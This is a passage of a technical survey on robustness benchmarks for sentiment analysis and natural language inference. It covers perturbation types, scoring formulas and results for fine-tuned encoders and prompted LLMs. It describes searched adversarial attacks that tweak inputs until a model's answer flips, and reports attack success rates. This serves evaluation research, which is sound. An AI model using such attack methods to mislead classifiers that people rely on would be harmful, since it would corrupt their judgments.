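# Robustness benchmarks for sentiment and natural language inference models, and whether their findings hold for large language models

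## The two tasks, the models and the idea of a perturbation test

Sentiment analysis and natural language inference (NLI) are two standard text classification tasks. In sentiment analysis, a program decides whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. In NLI, it reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Between roughly 2018 and 2022, researchers built many robustness benchmarks for both tasks. These benchmarks make controlled edits, called perturbations, to ordinary test items (adding a typo, inserting "not" or shuffling the words) and check whether a model's answer still fits. The models of that period were mostly fine-tuned encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are mid-sized networks with extra training on one task. Large language models (LLMs) now do the same tasks from a written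 instruction, and it is not obvious how many of the benchmarks' findings about the older models also hold for LLMs.

### The tasks and their data

Most sentiment benchmarks start from one of two collections of film reviews. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) describes the first, a set of 11,855 sentences from reviews in which three people judged every phrase. SST-2, the version with two labels, leaves out the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the data, and keeps 1,821 sentences for testing. Counting positive words is not enough to classify these sentences correctly. The paper gives the example "This film doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor", which is negative although nearly every opinion word in it is positive. The second collection, Stanford's *Large Movie Review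 Dataset*, which most papers call IMDB, has 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, all of them strongly for or against the film.

The two main NLI datasets were built in much the same way. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, which has about 570,000 pairs. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and were asked to write three new captions: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs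 and replaces the photo captions with text from ten genres of English, including telephone calls, fiction and government reports.

In both datasets, four further people labelled each test pair, and the majority of the five votes became the official label. A single annotator's vote matched that majority about 89% of the time. The "correct" answer therefore depends on human judgement even for unedited pairs, and people have to make that judgement again after an edit.

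### Why researchers began to edit the inputs

Scores on these datasets rose fast. In 2017 ESIM, then a strong neural model, reached 86.7% on SNLI, a few points below human accuracy, but only 72.2% on the new MNLI. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports 87.8% on MNLI for a RoBERTa-base model fine-tuned as a reference point, which is about how often one human annotator agrees with the majority.

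Scores also rose across a wider set of tasks. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine language-understanding tasks, including SST-2 and MNLI, into one benchmark with a public ranking. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the average score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019. Its human annotators, non-expert crowd workers who received brief instructions and 20 examples per task, averaged 87.1. Human baselines of this kind are less reliable than they look. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out that for one NLI task in SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, the human baseline rests on 100 test items and the majority vote of five workers. Even so, GLUE scores had little room left to rise.

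A high score on a test set of this kind can be misleading, because the test items come from the same source as the training items, often from the same crowd workers under the same instructions. A model can do well on both by learning a pattern in that source, such as that hypotheses containing "not" tend to be contradictions. Researchers call such a surface cue a shortcut.

The paper behind SST-2 already contains a small demonstration of testing models by editing their input. Socher and colleagues compared their own network with a simple classifier that counts word pairs. The network scored 85.4% on ordinary test sentences and the classifier 83.1%. The researchers then negated 21 positive sentences and counted how often each model's answer changed from positive to negative. The network's answer changed for 71.4% of the sentences and the classifier's for 19.0%, or four of the 21. The sample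 is tiny, but the gap between the models grew from about two percentage points on the standard test to more than fifty on the negated sentences.

Edits do not always reveal weaknesses, either. In *Robustness Gym*, Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial sentiment system on 172 sets of selected or altered examples. Its performance fell on 12 of the sets, by up to 18%.

### Kinds of edit and the right response to each

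The table below applies six kinds of edit common in this literature to one sentiment item and one NLI item. The sentiment sentence and its negation come from the test by Socher and colleagues. The NLI pair comes from SNLI, where all five annotators chose entailment. The remaining edits are illustrations. P stands for premise and H for hypothesis. Where a row shows only H, the premise is unchanged.

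| Edit | Sentiment item | NLI item | Effect on the label | What a good model should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | I liked every single minute of this film. | P: A soccer game with multiple males playing. H: Some men are playing a sport. | – | Answer "positive" and "entailment" |
| Spelling noise | I likd every sinlge minute of this film. | H: Some men are plyaing a sprot. | Label-preserving | Keep both answers |
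| Synonym | I enjoyed every single minute of this film. | H: Some guys are playing a sport. | Label-preserving | Keep both answers |
| Negation | I didn't like a single minute of this film. | H: No men are playing a sport. | Label-changing | Switch to "negative" and "contradiction" |
| Word deletion (all nouns) | I liked every single of this. | P: A with multiple playing. H: Some are playing a. | Information-removing | Fall towards chance wherever the missing words decided the answer |
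| Shuffling | film single of I minute every liked this | P: males with soccer a playing game multiple. H: sport a playing some are men. | Information-removing | Fall towards chance wherever word order decided the answer |
| Searched attack | I liked every single moment of this film. | H: Several men are playing a sport. | Label-preserving, if the search works as intended | Keep both answers |

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) formally distinguishes edits that preserve a label from edits that change it. Let x be the original text and y its correct label, let x′ be the edited text and y′ its correct label, and let f(x′) be the model's answer for the edited text. A label-preserving edit leaves y′ = y, while a label-changing edit makes y′ ≠ y. In both cases the model should give the correct label for the edited text, so that f(x′) = y′. The survey treats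 the two kinds of edit as complementary. A program that answered "positive" to every review would pass any number of spelling tests on positive reviews, but it would fail as soon as someone added a "not" that made the correct label negative.

Deletion and shuffling do not fit this scheme well, because y′ may not exist. Nobody can say whether "A with multiple playing" entails "Some are playing a". We can still predict how a model should do over many such items. If the edit has removed what the task needs, accuracy should drop to the level of guessing, which is a half with two equally common labels and a third with three. Accuracy above that level would look suspicious. How much an edit removes also depends on the task. Without its nouns, the film review still contains "liked", and a reader would readily call it positive, while the soccer pair has lost nearly everything that connected its two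 sentences.

Edits of the same type can belong to different classes, as negation shows most clearly. "No men are playing a sport" contradicts the soccer premise, but "Some men are not playing a sport" is neutral, since there may be spectators. In sentiment analysis, Socher and colleagues note that a film that is "not terrible" is not necessarily good. Some negations even preserve the meaning, and *perturber* (2026), a toolkit for editing the questions put to LLMs, includes a rewrite of this type. Synonym replacement is meant to preserve the label but can change it. Wang and colleagues cite a check of several supposedly label-preserving methods in which a significant share of the edited texts had changed label or left human raters divided. A model's apparent failure on such an item may be due to a flaw in the item.

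A searched attack tailors the edit to one model. A program starts from an item that the model gets right and tries one small change after another, checking the model's output, until the answer flips. Another model might require quite different words. In the other rows of the table, the experimenter fixes the edit beforehand and applies it to every model. The two searched edits in the table look harmless because they are meant to look that way to a person.

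Most of these benchmarks use typed perturbations, which are edits labeled by kind, so that researchers can count the failures for each kind of edit. Researchers also use challenge sets, whose items are written from scratch or selected to expose one suspected weakness.

### Fine-tuned encoders and prompted language models

Researchers first train an encoder such as BERT to fill in hidden words in large amounts of plain text. They then attach a small output layer with one slot per label and continue training on labelled examples of a single task. For MNLI, that means about 393,000 sentence pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis followed common practice and passed the whole training set through their encoders three times. The resulting model can only choose one of the task's labels, and it has had ample opportunity to learn both intended and accidental regularities in the dataset.

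A prompted LLM gets no such training at the time of the test. It receives the item inside an instruction, which in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiment ended "Answer with one word: entailment, neutral, or contradiction." For the LLMs they ran themselves, they took the word to which the model assigned the highest probability among the three as its answer. For models available only through a provider, they sent the same instruction and collected the reply. Some experiments also put a few solved examples into the prompt, but this does not change the model's weights.

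On MNLI, the newer models mostly do not start from a much higher level than the older ones. RoBERTa-base, with about 124 million parameters, scores 87.8% on unedited items in that comparison. OLMo 3 32B, an open LLM some 250 times larger, scores 89.3%, GPT-4o 81.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 74.2%. The gap is wider on ANLI, an NLI dataset with hypotheses that people wrote to fool strong models. Qwen3.8-27B scores 75.2% there, against 56.1% for a larger RoBERTa whose training included ANLI itself. A ten-point drop after an edit means something different at each of these starting levels, which is one reason the scoring formulas correct for them.

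*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) is the most systematic study of fine-tuned models. It covers 19 models from five families of encoders and text generators (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, OPT, GPT-2 and T5), ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on 13 datasets with three random seeds, using the same training method throughout so that the results would show the effect of model size.

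The two groups overlap, because a prompted model may already have been trained on the task. Gupta and colleagues prompted Flan-T5 with instructions and eight examples, but its general instruction training had already included the training data for nearly all the tasks in question. The text collections used to train LLMs may also contain benchmark items, a problem known as contamination, and outsiders cannot check for this in most commercial models.

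### Three senses of "carrying over"

Suppose that an encoder loses 20 points of accuracy when someone negates the input and 5 points when someone adds typos, while an LLM loses 4 points and 1 point. The old finding then holds for the ranking of the two perturbations, since negation still does more harm than typos, but not for the size of the losses, which are a fifth as large. These figures don't show whether the two models fail for the same reason.

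The size of a failure is the easiest of these to state but perhaps the hardest to compare fairly, because both models must be tested on the same items, with edits of the same strength and a score that means the same thing for each. Much of the recent work on LLMs uses other tasks. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reworded test questions with synonyms and put them to 23 LLMs, with examples from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on general and specialist knowledge. The examples of changed answers in *perturber* come from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Such studies can show that rewording still changes LLM scores, but not whether the loss on film reviews has grown or shrunk since BERT. *Lost in Inference* (2024) does keep to one of the original tasks, natural language inference, by testing LLMs on SNLI and MNLI.

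The ranking of edit types by how much they harm a model can stay the same even if every individual score changes. Rankings are also easier to compare across models, since each model only has to be measured against itself, but this requires testing several kinds of edit on the same model. The ranking also depends on how heavily each edit is applied. Swapping one letter changes a text much less than removing every noun, and an experimenter who put a typo into every word might well find that spelling errors did the most harm.

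Accuracy alone is rarely enough to show why a model fails, or why it succeeds when it should not. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis describe this problem for LLMs that still label MNLI pairs correctly after all the nouns are removed. The model may have seen the items during training and recognise what is left of them, or the remaining words may contain a shortcut. If the model relies on memory, it should still label items correctly more often when their text appears in the training data than when it does not. If it relies on shortcuts, the items it still labels correctly should be those that a simple classifier can solve from the hypothesis alone, and they should lose that advantage once the edit removes the words that carry the cue.

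## How a robustness failure is scored

Researchers use several measures to compare how badly models fail. Suppose a sentiment model labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly. After a researcher adds typos to all 100, the model gets 12 of those 90 wrong but 7 of the other 10 right. The failure can be scored as 5% (the net drop in correct labels across all 100 reviews), 13% (the share of originally correct labels that became wrong) or 19% (the share of all reviews whose labels went from right to wrong or from wrong to right).

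### Lost accuracy and changed answers

The most common measure is the accuracy drop:

drop = s_clean − s_pert

Here s_clean is the model's accuracy on the original items and s_pert is its accuracy on the edited ones. In the example, accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, a net drop of 5 points, because the 7 gains cancel 7 of the 12 losses. The drop alone would make the model look fairly steady, although its answer changed on almost a fifth of the reviews.

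A published drop may also be the largest of several. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on noisy and reworded exam questions and reported the largest drop within each group of edits. For Claude Opus 4.5, the six word-level edits lowered the score by 0.19 to 6.49 points, so the figure for the group is 6.49, about twice the average of 3.2. A group with more edits will tend to look more harmful just because it has more chances to include a large drop.

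The rate of changed predictions compares the model's two answers with each other, without looking at the correct label:

change rate = 100 × (number of items with f(x′) ≠ f(x)) / (number of items)

The rate in the example is 19%, since 12 answers went from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so researchers can apply it to unlabelled text as long as they trust the edit to preserve the label. CheckList, a testing method that Gupta and colleagues applied to their fine-tuned models, includes "invariance tests" of this type. But a program that always answers "positive" gets a perfect score of zero, and a low rate is a bad result when the edit changes the correct label.

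Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, a set of tests covering edits from spelling to dialect, get around this by counting changes in correctness. Let o be 1 if the model is right on the original item and 0 if it is wrong, and let m be the same for the modified item, judged against that item's own label. Their "unrobustness" score is

U = 100 × (average of |m − o| over all items)

This works for both label-preserving and label-changing edits. With two labels and a label-preserving edit, U equals the change rate, again 19% in the example. With three labels, U can be lower than the change rate because the model can switch from one wrong label to another, such as from "neutral" to "contradiction" when the correct answer is "entailment".

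U also counts it as a failure when an edit turns a model's wrong answer into a right one. Otmakhova and colleagues argue that such a model still depends on how someone happened to write the text. That seems fair when the edit is a typo, but harsher when it adds an opinion word to a review, since the word may simply make the verdict clearer. The sets are small, with around 100 modified items for each kind of edit, so one item changes U by about one point.

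### Attack success and contrast-set consistency

For searched attacks, the usual measure is the attack success rate. Let C be the set of items that the model labels correctly before any edit. Then

attack success rate = 100 × (number of items in C for which the search finds an edit with f(x′) ≠ y) / (number of items in C)

If we treat the typos in the example as an attack, the model mislabelled 12 of the 90 reviews it had previously labelled correctly, or 13%. The 7 gains don't count because those reviews were never in C.

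In this formula, y is the label of the original text, so a model counts as fooled even if the edit changed the correct label and the model's new answer is right. Gupta and colleagues propose a stricter rate that excludes both these cases and edits that a detector would catch.

An attack success rate also depends on how many edits the program could try. The rate is based on the worst edit found for each item, and a program allowed a thousand attempts will find more damaging edits than one allowed ten. A model can therefore have a 90% attack success rate under a long search and still be unaffected by nearly every ordinary typo. For this reason, many papers also report the average number of queries to the model and the share of words or characters changed.

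The attack success rate is calculated only over items the model labelled correctly before the attack, so it doesn't show the model's clean accuracy. For example, if two models have clean accuracies of 90% and 60% and the attack success rate is 50% for both, they label 45% and 30% of all items correctly under attack.

A contrast set calls for a different kind of count. Each set consists of a test item and slightly edited versions of it, mostly with a different correct label. Gardner and colleagues, who introduced contrast sets in 2020, proposed to give credit only for complete sets:

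consistency = 100 × (number of sets in which every answer is right) / (number of sets)

Consistency is a usefully strict measure because it counts a set as correct only if the model classifies every example in it correctly. If each set pairs a positive review with a negative edit of it, a program that always answers "positive" has an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of zero. Random guessing would get both reviews right in about a quarter of the pairs.

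However, consistency is easy to misread when compared with ordinary accuracy. It can never exceed accuracy on the original items, because a set scores zero if the model gets the original wrong. Suppose a model gets 90% of the originals and 80% of the edited versions right, with two items per set. Its consistency must be between 70% and 80%, and would be 72% if the two kinds of error were independent. So when Gupta and colleagues report that Flan-T5's consistency is well below its accuracy on the originals, some of that gap comes from how consistency is calculated. Consistency also depends on set size. With independent errors and 90% accuracy on every item, it is 81% for sets of two and 59% for sets of five. Comparing consistency between two datasets therefore means little unless their sets are about the same size.

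### Allowing for chance

None of these measures takes account of how well a model would do by guessing. Retention does. It is the share of above-chance performance that survives the edit:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

where c is the accuracy of random guessing. R is 100 if the model loses nothing, 0 if it falls to the level of guessing and negative if it does worse than that.

The same fall in accuracy, from 90% to 70%, gives a different R depending on the number of labels. In sentiment analysis with two labels, chance accuracy c is 50%, so the model goes from 40 points above chance to 20, and R = 50. In NLI with three labels, c is 33.3%, so the model goes from 56.7 points above chance to 36.7, and R is about 65. The sentiment model has lost half of its above-chance accuracy and the NLI model about a third. The NLI model would have to fall to 61.7% to lose half.

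Similar drops in accuracy can correspond to very different retention. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all nouns from the test items of MNLI and of RTE, a small NLI dataset with only two labels (entailment or not). The accuracy of RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on each task, fell from 87.8% to 72.8% on MNLI and from 70.8% to 54.0% on RTE. The drops are similar, at 15.0 and 16.8 points, but the model retained 72% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI and 19% on RTE.

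Retention depends on the choice of baseline, c. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis set c to one divided by the number of labels, which is the expected accuracy of random guessing. But always choosing the most common label scores higher when the labels are not equally common. In their test, 131 of the 277 RTE items have one label and 146 have the other, so this strategy would score 52.7%. Measured from that baseline, RoBERTa keeps about 7% of its advantage instead of 19%.

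R is also unstable when a model's clean accuracy is barely above chance. With two labels, a drop from 54% to 52% gives R = 50, the same as a drop from 90% to 70%, but on a test the size of RTE the first drop is a difference of only five or six items. It helps to check s_clean before relying on any value of R.

Finally, a high R is good news after a typo but suspicious after an edit that removes what the task needs.

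### Answer bias and centred accuracy

Damaged input can make an LLM favour one answer regardless of the item. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of unedited MNLI items, and to 87% after the nouns were removed. Accuracy falls when this happens. The model may have lost the information that distinguishes the items, or it may still have some of that information while a general preference for one answer outweighs it.

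Centred accuracy removes the preference. It uses the model's score for each possible answer, here its log probability, where a value closer to zero means a more probable answer. The invented table below shows three NLI items after an edit.

| Item | Correct answer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entailment | −1.0 | −0.6 | −3.0 | Neutral |
| 2 | Neutral | −2.6 | −0.2 | −2.6 | Neutral |
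| 3 | Contradiction | −2.4 | −0.7 | −1.0 | Neutral |
| Average | | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.2 | |

The model answers "neutral" on all three items and gets one right, which is chance level. But it scores "entailment" much higher on the item where that label is correct than on the other two, and the same is true of "contradiction".

To centre the scores, we subtract each column's average from every score in that column. Then we choose the highest score in each row as before.

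| Item | Correct answer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entailment | +1.0 | −0.1 | −0.8 | Entailment |
| 2 | Neutral | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 | Neutral |
| 3 | Contradiction | −0.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 | Contradiction |

All three answers are now right, even though the calculation did not use the correct labels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compute the averages separately for each kind of edit, because each kind may bias the model towards a different answer.

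The correction can be large. On MNLI without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy and 49% by centred accuracy. For GPT-4o, centring reduces the drop on the same test from 28.2 to 20.9 points. Centring can also increase the drop. OLMo 3 7B, which hardly shifts towards one answer on RTE, loses 21.7 points there by raw accuracy and 23.5 after centring.

As a check, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also computed the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model's scores rank items with a given label above items without it. AUC does not depend on the score threshold between answers, so a constant preference for one answer cannot affect it. Qwen3.8-27B gave one answer to 90% of RTE items without nouns. It lost 35.7 points of raw accuracy, 25.3 of centred accuracy and 24.0 of AUC, which suggests that about ten points of the raw loss came from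 the preference alone.

Centring works best if the labels in the test are roughly balanced. If 90% of the reviews in a test are positive, a model should score "positive" higher on average, and subtracting the averages would penalize it for this. The method also requires access to the answer scores. Some providers return only the text of the reply, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had to use raw accuracy for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7.

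The 49% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the better guide to how much information about the label remains in the model's scores. The 22% is the relevant figure for someone who sends damaged text to the model, because that person gets its raw answers.

### A drop weighted by the starting score

In an earlier version of their paper, Otmakhova and colleagues scored models by a weighted difference in place of U:

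weighted difference = (B − A) × log A / log 100

A is the score before the edit and B the score after it, both in percent, so a loss is negative. The factor log A / log 100 equals 1 when A is 100 and shrinks as A falls. It is meant to make a fall from 90 to 80 count for more than a fall from 50 to 40. The factor is 0.977 at 90, so the first fall scores −9.77, and 0.849 at 50, so the second scores −8.49.

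Retention, the share of a model's above-chance performance that remains, ranks these two drops in the opposite order from the weighted difference. In three-label NLI, a model that falls from 90% to 80% keeps 82% of its above-chance performance, while one that falls from 50% to 40% keeps only 40%. The weighted difference ranks the first drop as more serious because it gives more weight to losses from a high score.

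Retention seems the better measure of whether an ability survives an edit, because the weighted difference doesn't account for chance. A two-label model that starts at 50% has no ability to lose, yet a fall to 40% scores almost as badly as a real loss from 90% to 80%. The weighting makes very little difference for strong models anyway. BERT's weighted difference of −16.43 on negated SST-2 sentences, for example, corresponds to a plain drop of just under 17 points.

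### Separating hard items from unstable ones

An LLM can get an item wrong because the item is too hard for it in any wording, or because of one particular wording. Romanou and colleagues separate these two causes by splitting the variance of a model's results. They give the model each item in several wordings and score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The following table uses invented data.

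| Item | Original | Typos | Synonyms | Extra spaces | Share right | Variance within item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | | |

The accuracy drop is zero for every edit. But the model's result on items 2 and 3 depends entirely on the wording, and the variance makes this visible. Write Y for the entries in the table, D for the item and P for the wording. Then

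Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P(Y | D)) + E_D(Var_P(Y | D))

The left side is the variance of all sixteen entries. A column of ones and zeros with a share p of ones has variance p(1 − p), which here is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The part due to item difficulty is the variance of the items' average scores. Averaging each item over its wordings gives 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the variance of these four numbers is 0.125. The part due to wording is the average of the variances within each item. These are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so their average is also 0.125. The two parts add up to the total variance, 0.25. Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as the share due to wording, which here is 0.125 / 0.25 = 50%. To score a model over several benchmarks, they add up the wording parts and the totals separately before dividing, so a benchmark with very little variance has very little effect on the score.

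Brittleness is a share of total variance, so it can be high even when few items are unstable. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 items correctly in every wording and the last one correctly in half of them. The wording part is 0.25 / 100 = 0.0025 and the total variance is 0.995 × 0.005, or just under 0.005. Brittleness is again about 50%, although only one item in a hundred is unstable, compared with two in four in the table. Romanou and colleagues report that wording accounts for roughly half the variance in most of the open models they tested, but this doesn't mean that rewording changes those models' results on half the questions. Interpreting the finding requires the size of the wording part as well as its share.

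There is a further complication with LLMs, which often choose their words partly at random. The same model may answer the same question correctly on Monday and incorrectly on Tuesday. If we write R for the run (not for retention, in this formula only), the full split has three parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P,R(Y | D)) + E_D(Var_P(E_R(Y | D, P))) + E_D,P(Var_R(Y | D, P))

Variation in a model's scores comes from the difficulty of the item, the effect of the wording averaged over many runs, and the variation between runs for one item in one wording. Estimating the last part requires asking the identical question several times. Romanou and colleagues asked each question once, so their estimate of the wording effect includes any random variation, and they present their figures as an upper limit on sensitivity to wording. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, which should remove most of the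 randomness, though some can remain in models that run on a provider's servers.

A model that is unaffected by typos or spaces, but has an even chance of getting items 2 and 3 right on any attempt, could easily produce the same sixteen entries as in the table. The change rate and U share this weakness, since some answers would change even if nobody edited the text. A fine-tuned encoder normally gives the same answer to the same text every time, so an LLM tested in a single run may look more sensitive than an encoder for reasons unrelated to the edits.

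### How the measure can reverse a comparison

When nouns are removed from RTE, RoBERTa-base's accuracy falls from 70.8% to 54.0%. Qwen3.8-27B's falls from 91.3% to 55.6%, or to about 67% after centring. The table applies several of the measures to these figures from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis. RoBERTa's values all come from plain accuracy.

| Measure | RoBERTa-base | Qwen3.8-27B | Smaller loss |
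|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 16.8 points | 35.7 points | RoBERTa |
| Weighted difference | −15.5 | −35.0 | RoBERTa |
| Retention | 19% | 14% | RoBERTa |
| Accuracy drop, Qwen centred | 16.8 points | 25.3 points | RoBERTa |
| Retention, Qwen centred | 19% | 40% | Qwen |

The encoder loses much less accuracy than Qwen, but it started only 20.8 points above chance, so a 35.7-point loss would have put it far below chance. The two models score similarly on retention, which corrects for their different starting points. Once centring also removes Qwen's preference for one answer, Qwen keeps twice as large a share of its performance as the encoder does.

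The last row compares a centred score with an uncentred one, so even that comparison is not quite like for like. If RoBERTa also shifts towards one label when the nouns are missing, centring would raise its 19% too. The reversal also depends on the gap between the models' starting scores. On MNLI, where both models start at around 88%, RoBERTa has the smaller loss by all five measures.

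## Spelling noise, informal text and rewording

The mildest edits in this literature change only the spelling, style or word choice of a test item and keep its correct answer the same. A good model should keep nearly all of its accuracy on them. Fine-tuned encoders often did not, and LLMs still lose accuracy. Part of the loss occurs because some edits damaged the test items more than their designers intended.

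### How the edits are made

Most spelling edits follow simple rules, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) uses a typical set. Its program picks a random word and inserts, deletes or doubles one letter, swaps two neighbouring letters, or replaces a letter with one beside it on the keyboard ("Monister" for "Minister"). It can also put a word in capitals or replace it with a misspelling from Wikipedia's list of common ones. Romanou and colleagues also edit the spaces, by merging two words, splitting one, or inserting runs of up to ten spaces inside the text.

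Rewording is harder to automate. Moradi and Samwald took synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. This method largely ignores context, so it turned "What precious stone is a form of pure carbon?" into a question about a "valued rock", and "golf ball" into "golf game ball". Newer studies use an LLM to reword text. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase exam questions in three ways: by changing the words, by changing the sentence structure, and freely. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* used Llama 3.3 70B to substitute synonyms. To change sentence structure, it first parsed each sentence to find which transformations the grammar allowed, such as active to passive, and then had the same LLM apply one.

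Several toolkits package such edits for reuse. TextFlint (2021) works in English and Chinese. It combines general edits, task-specific edits, attacks found by search, and tools for testing on selected subsets of the data. For *NL-Augmenter*, Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021) collected edits from other researchers instead of writing them all themselves. Contributors submitted short Python programs with test cases and became co-authors if their code passed review. The resulting toolkit had 117 edits and 23 filters that select existing items by a property such as length.

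Dhole and colleagues deliberately accept a looser standard than logical equivalence. Their edits may introduce noise, change the style or produce a near-paraphrase, as long as a person can still tell what the text means. Contributors tag their code, and one tag marks edits that may alter the meaning. This looser standard seems reasonable for film reviews, where a near-paraphrase rarely turns praise into criticism. It is riskier for NLI, because replacing "boy" with "man" in a hypothesis can change the label.

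### Checking that an edit is harmless

Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to compare edited texts with the originals. Each participant judged 30 texts with spelling changes, repeated words or altered verb forms, and on average they found 94% of these understandable and unchanged in meaning. The test was fairly easy because participants could use the original to work out any unreadable word.

Each participant also judged 20 texts in which the program had replaced words with synonyms, deleted words, changed their order or altered a negation. Of these, 39% still made sense and fitted their label, 12% made sense but needed a different label, and 49% no longer made sense. The study has no separate figure for synonym replacements, which may have done better than the other three types of change. For the main experiment, three annotators checked the synonym, deletion and negation items by hand, correcting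 labels and discarding nonsense until they had 200 usable items per dataset. Each check took about a minute, which is why few researchers do this for thousands of items.

Romanou and colleagues used both human experts and an LLM judge to check whether their edits were harmless, meaning that the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. For the four riskiest edits (typos, merged words, split words and deleted function words), GPT-5 checked 100 edited questions per edit and benchmark, 2,400 in all, and flagged five. In one kind of failure, a program had split the phrase "greater than", which damaged the question's logic. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases.

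That agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because GPT-5 objected to only 0.2% of items. Most of the 6% disagreement therefore probably consists of items that a human considered damaged and GPT-5 did not. If the experts did reject around 6% of the edited questions, broken items could explain a noticeable part of an accuracy drop of five or nine points.

The same researchers had people rate GPT-4o's paraphrases on a five-point scale, and about 98% of the ratings were a 4 or a 5. They also used a text embedding model to compare the original and edited questions, and the average similarity was 0.96 out of 1. The similarity score is weak evidence that the meaning was unchanged, because a sentence and its negation can also score high.

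### What a single typo did to the encoders

Moradi and Samwald fine-tuned four models on clean text and tested them on edited text. The models were the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, plus ELMo, an older model that builds its representation of each word from the letters. One of the five tasks was sentiment analysis on SST. They describe the data as the five-label version, but accuracies above 90% are typical of the two-label version. The table gives accuracy in percent with at most one edit per sentence.

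| Edit | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 87.6 |
| Letter replaced by a neighbouring key | 75.5 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 76.2 |
| Two letters swapped | 78.3 | 76.2 | 73.8 | 78.1 |
| Common misspelling | 62.0 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 64.1 |
| Letter case changed | 76.7 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Synonym | 67.5 | 74.2 | 74.1 | 73.1 |
| Word repeated | 87.6 | 90.1 | 88.5 | 80.6 |
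| Verb tense changed | 90.1 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 82.9 |

BERT's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 75.5% after one wrong key. Chance is 50% with two labels, so BERT kept 60% of its above-chance accuracy. Spelling edits lowered ELMo's accuracy by 11.2 points on average, compared with 17 to 18 for the other models, and Moradi and Samwald suggest that its letter-based design helped. But all four models scored between 75% and 77% after one wrong key, so ELMo's smaller loss mostly reflects its lower starting accuracy.

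These losses are strangely large. A typo in a random word of a film review will usually miss the few words that express the opinion. BERT's average loss from spelling edits rose only from 17.4 points with one edit to 21.3 with up to four, though four typos should do much more damage than one if each had its own chance of hitting one of those words. The 30-point loss from a single common misspelling is also hard to explain, since real misspellings occur in the web text some of these models were trained on. That edit applies only to sentences that contain a word from Wikipedia's list, so the score may come from an unusual part of the test set. The synonym scores are based on 200 items and are uncertain by about six points either way.

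The ranking of edits seems more reliable than the size of the losses. Repeating a word or changing the tense lowered every model's score less than any spelling edit did. The difference was small for ELMo, which scored 80.6% with a repeated word and 79.7% with an inserted letter.

 

### Why some edits do more harm than others

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, hypothesised that such differences arise because a model's accuracy falls most under the edits it could most easily learn to detect. A robust model gives the same answer with or without a typo, and this may be harder to achieve when the typo stands out strongly in the model's representation of the text.

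To measure how easily a model learns to detect an edit, the researchers discard the real labels and assign each training text to class 0 or class 1 at random. They then apply the edit, such as keyboard typos, to a share p of the texts in class 1 and to none in class 0. Nothing else distinguishes the classes, so a model trained on these texts can only learn to recognise the edit. The labels have to be random because, if the typos were only in positive reviews, the model could also use the praise to tell the classes apart.

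For the test, they take new texts from class 1 and compare the model's accuracy on them with and without the edit:

learnability = (accuracy with the edit) − (accuracy without the edit)

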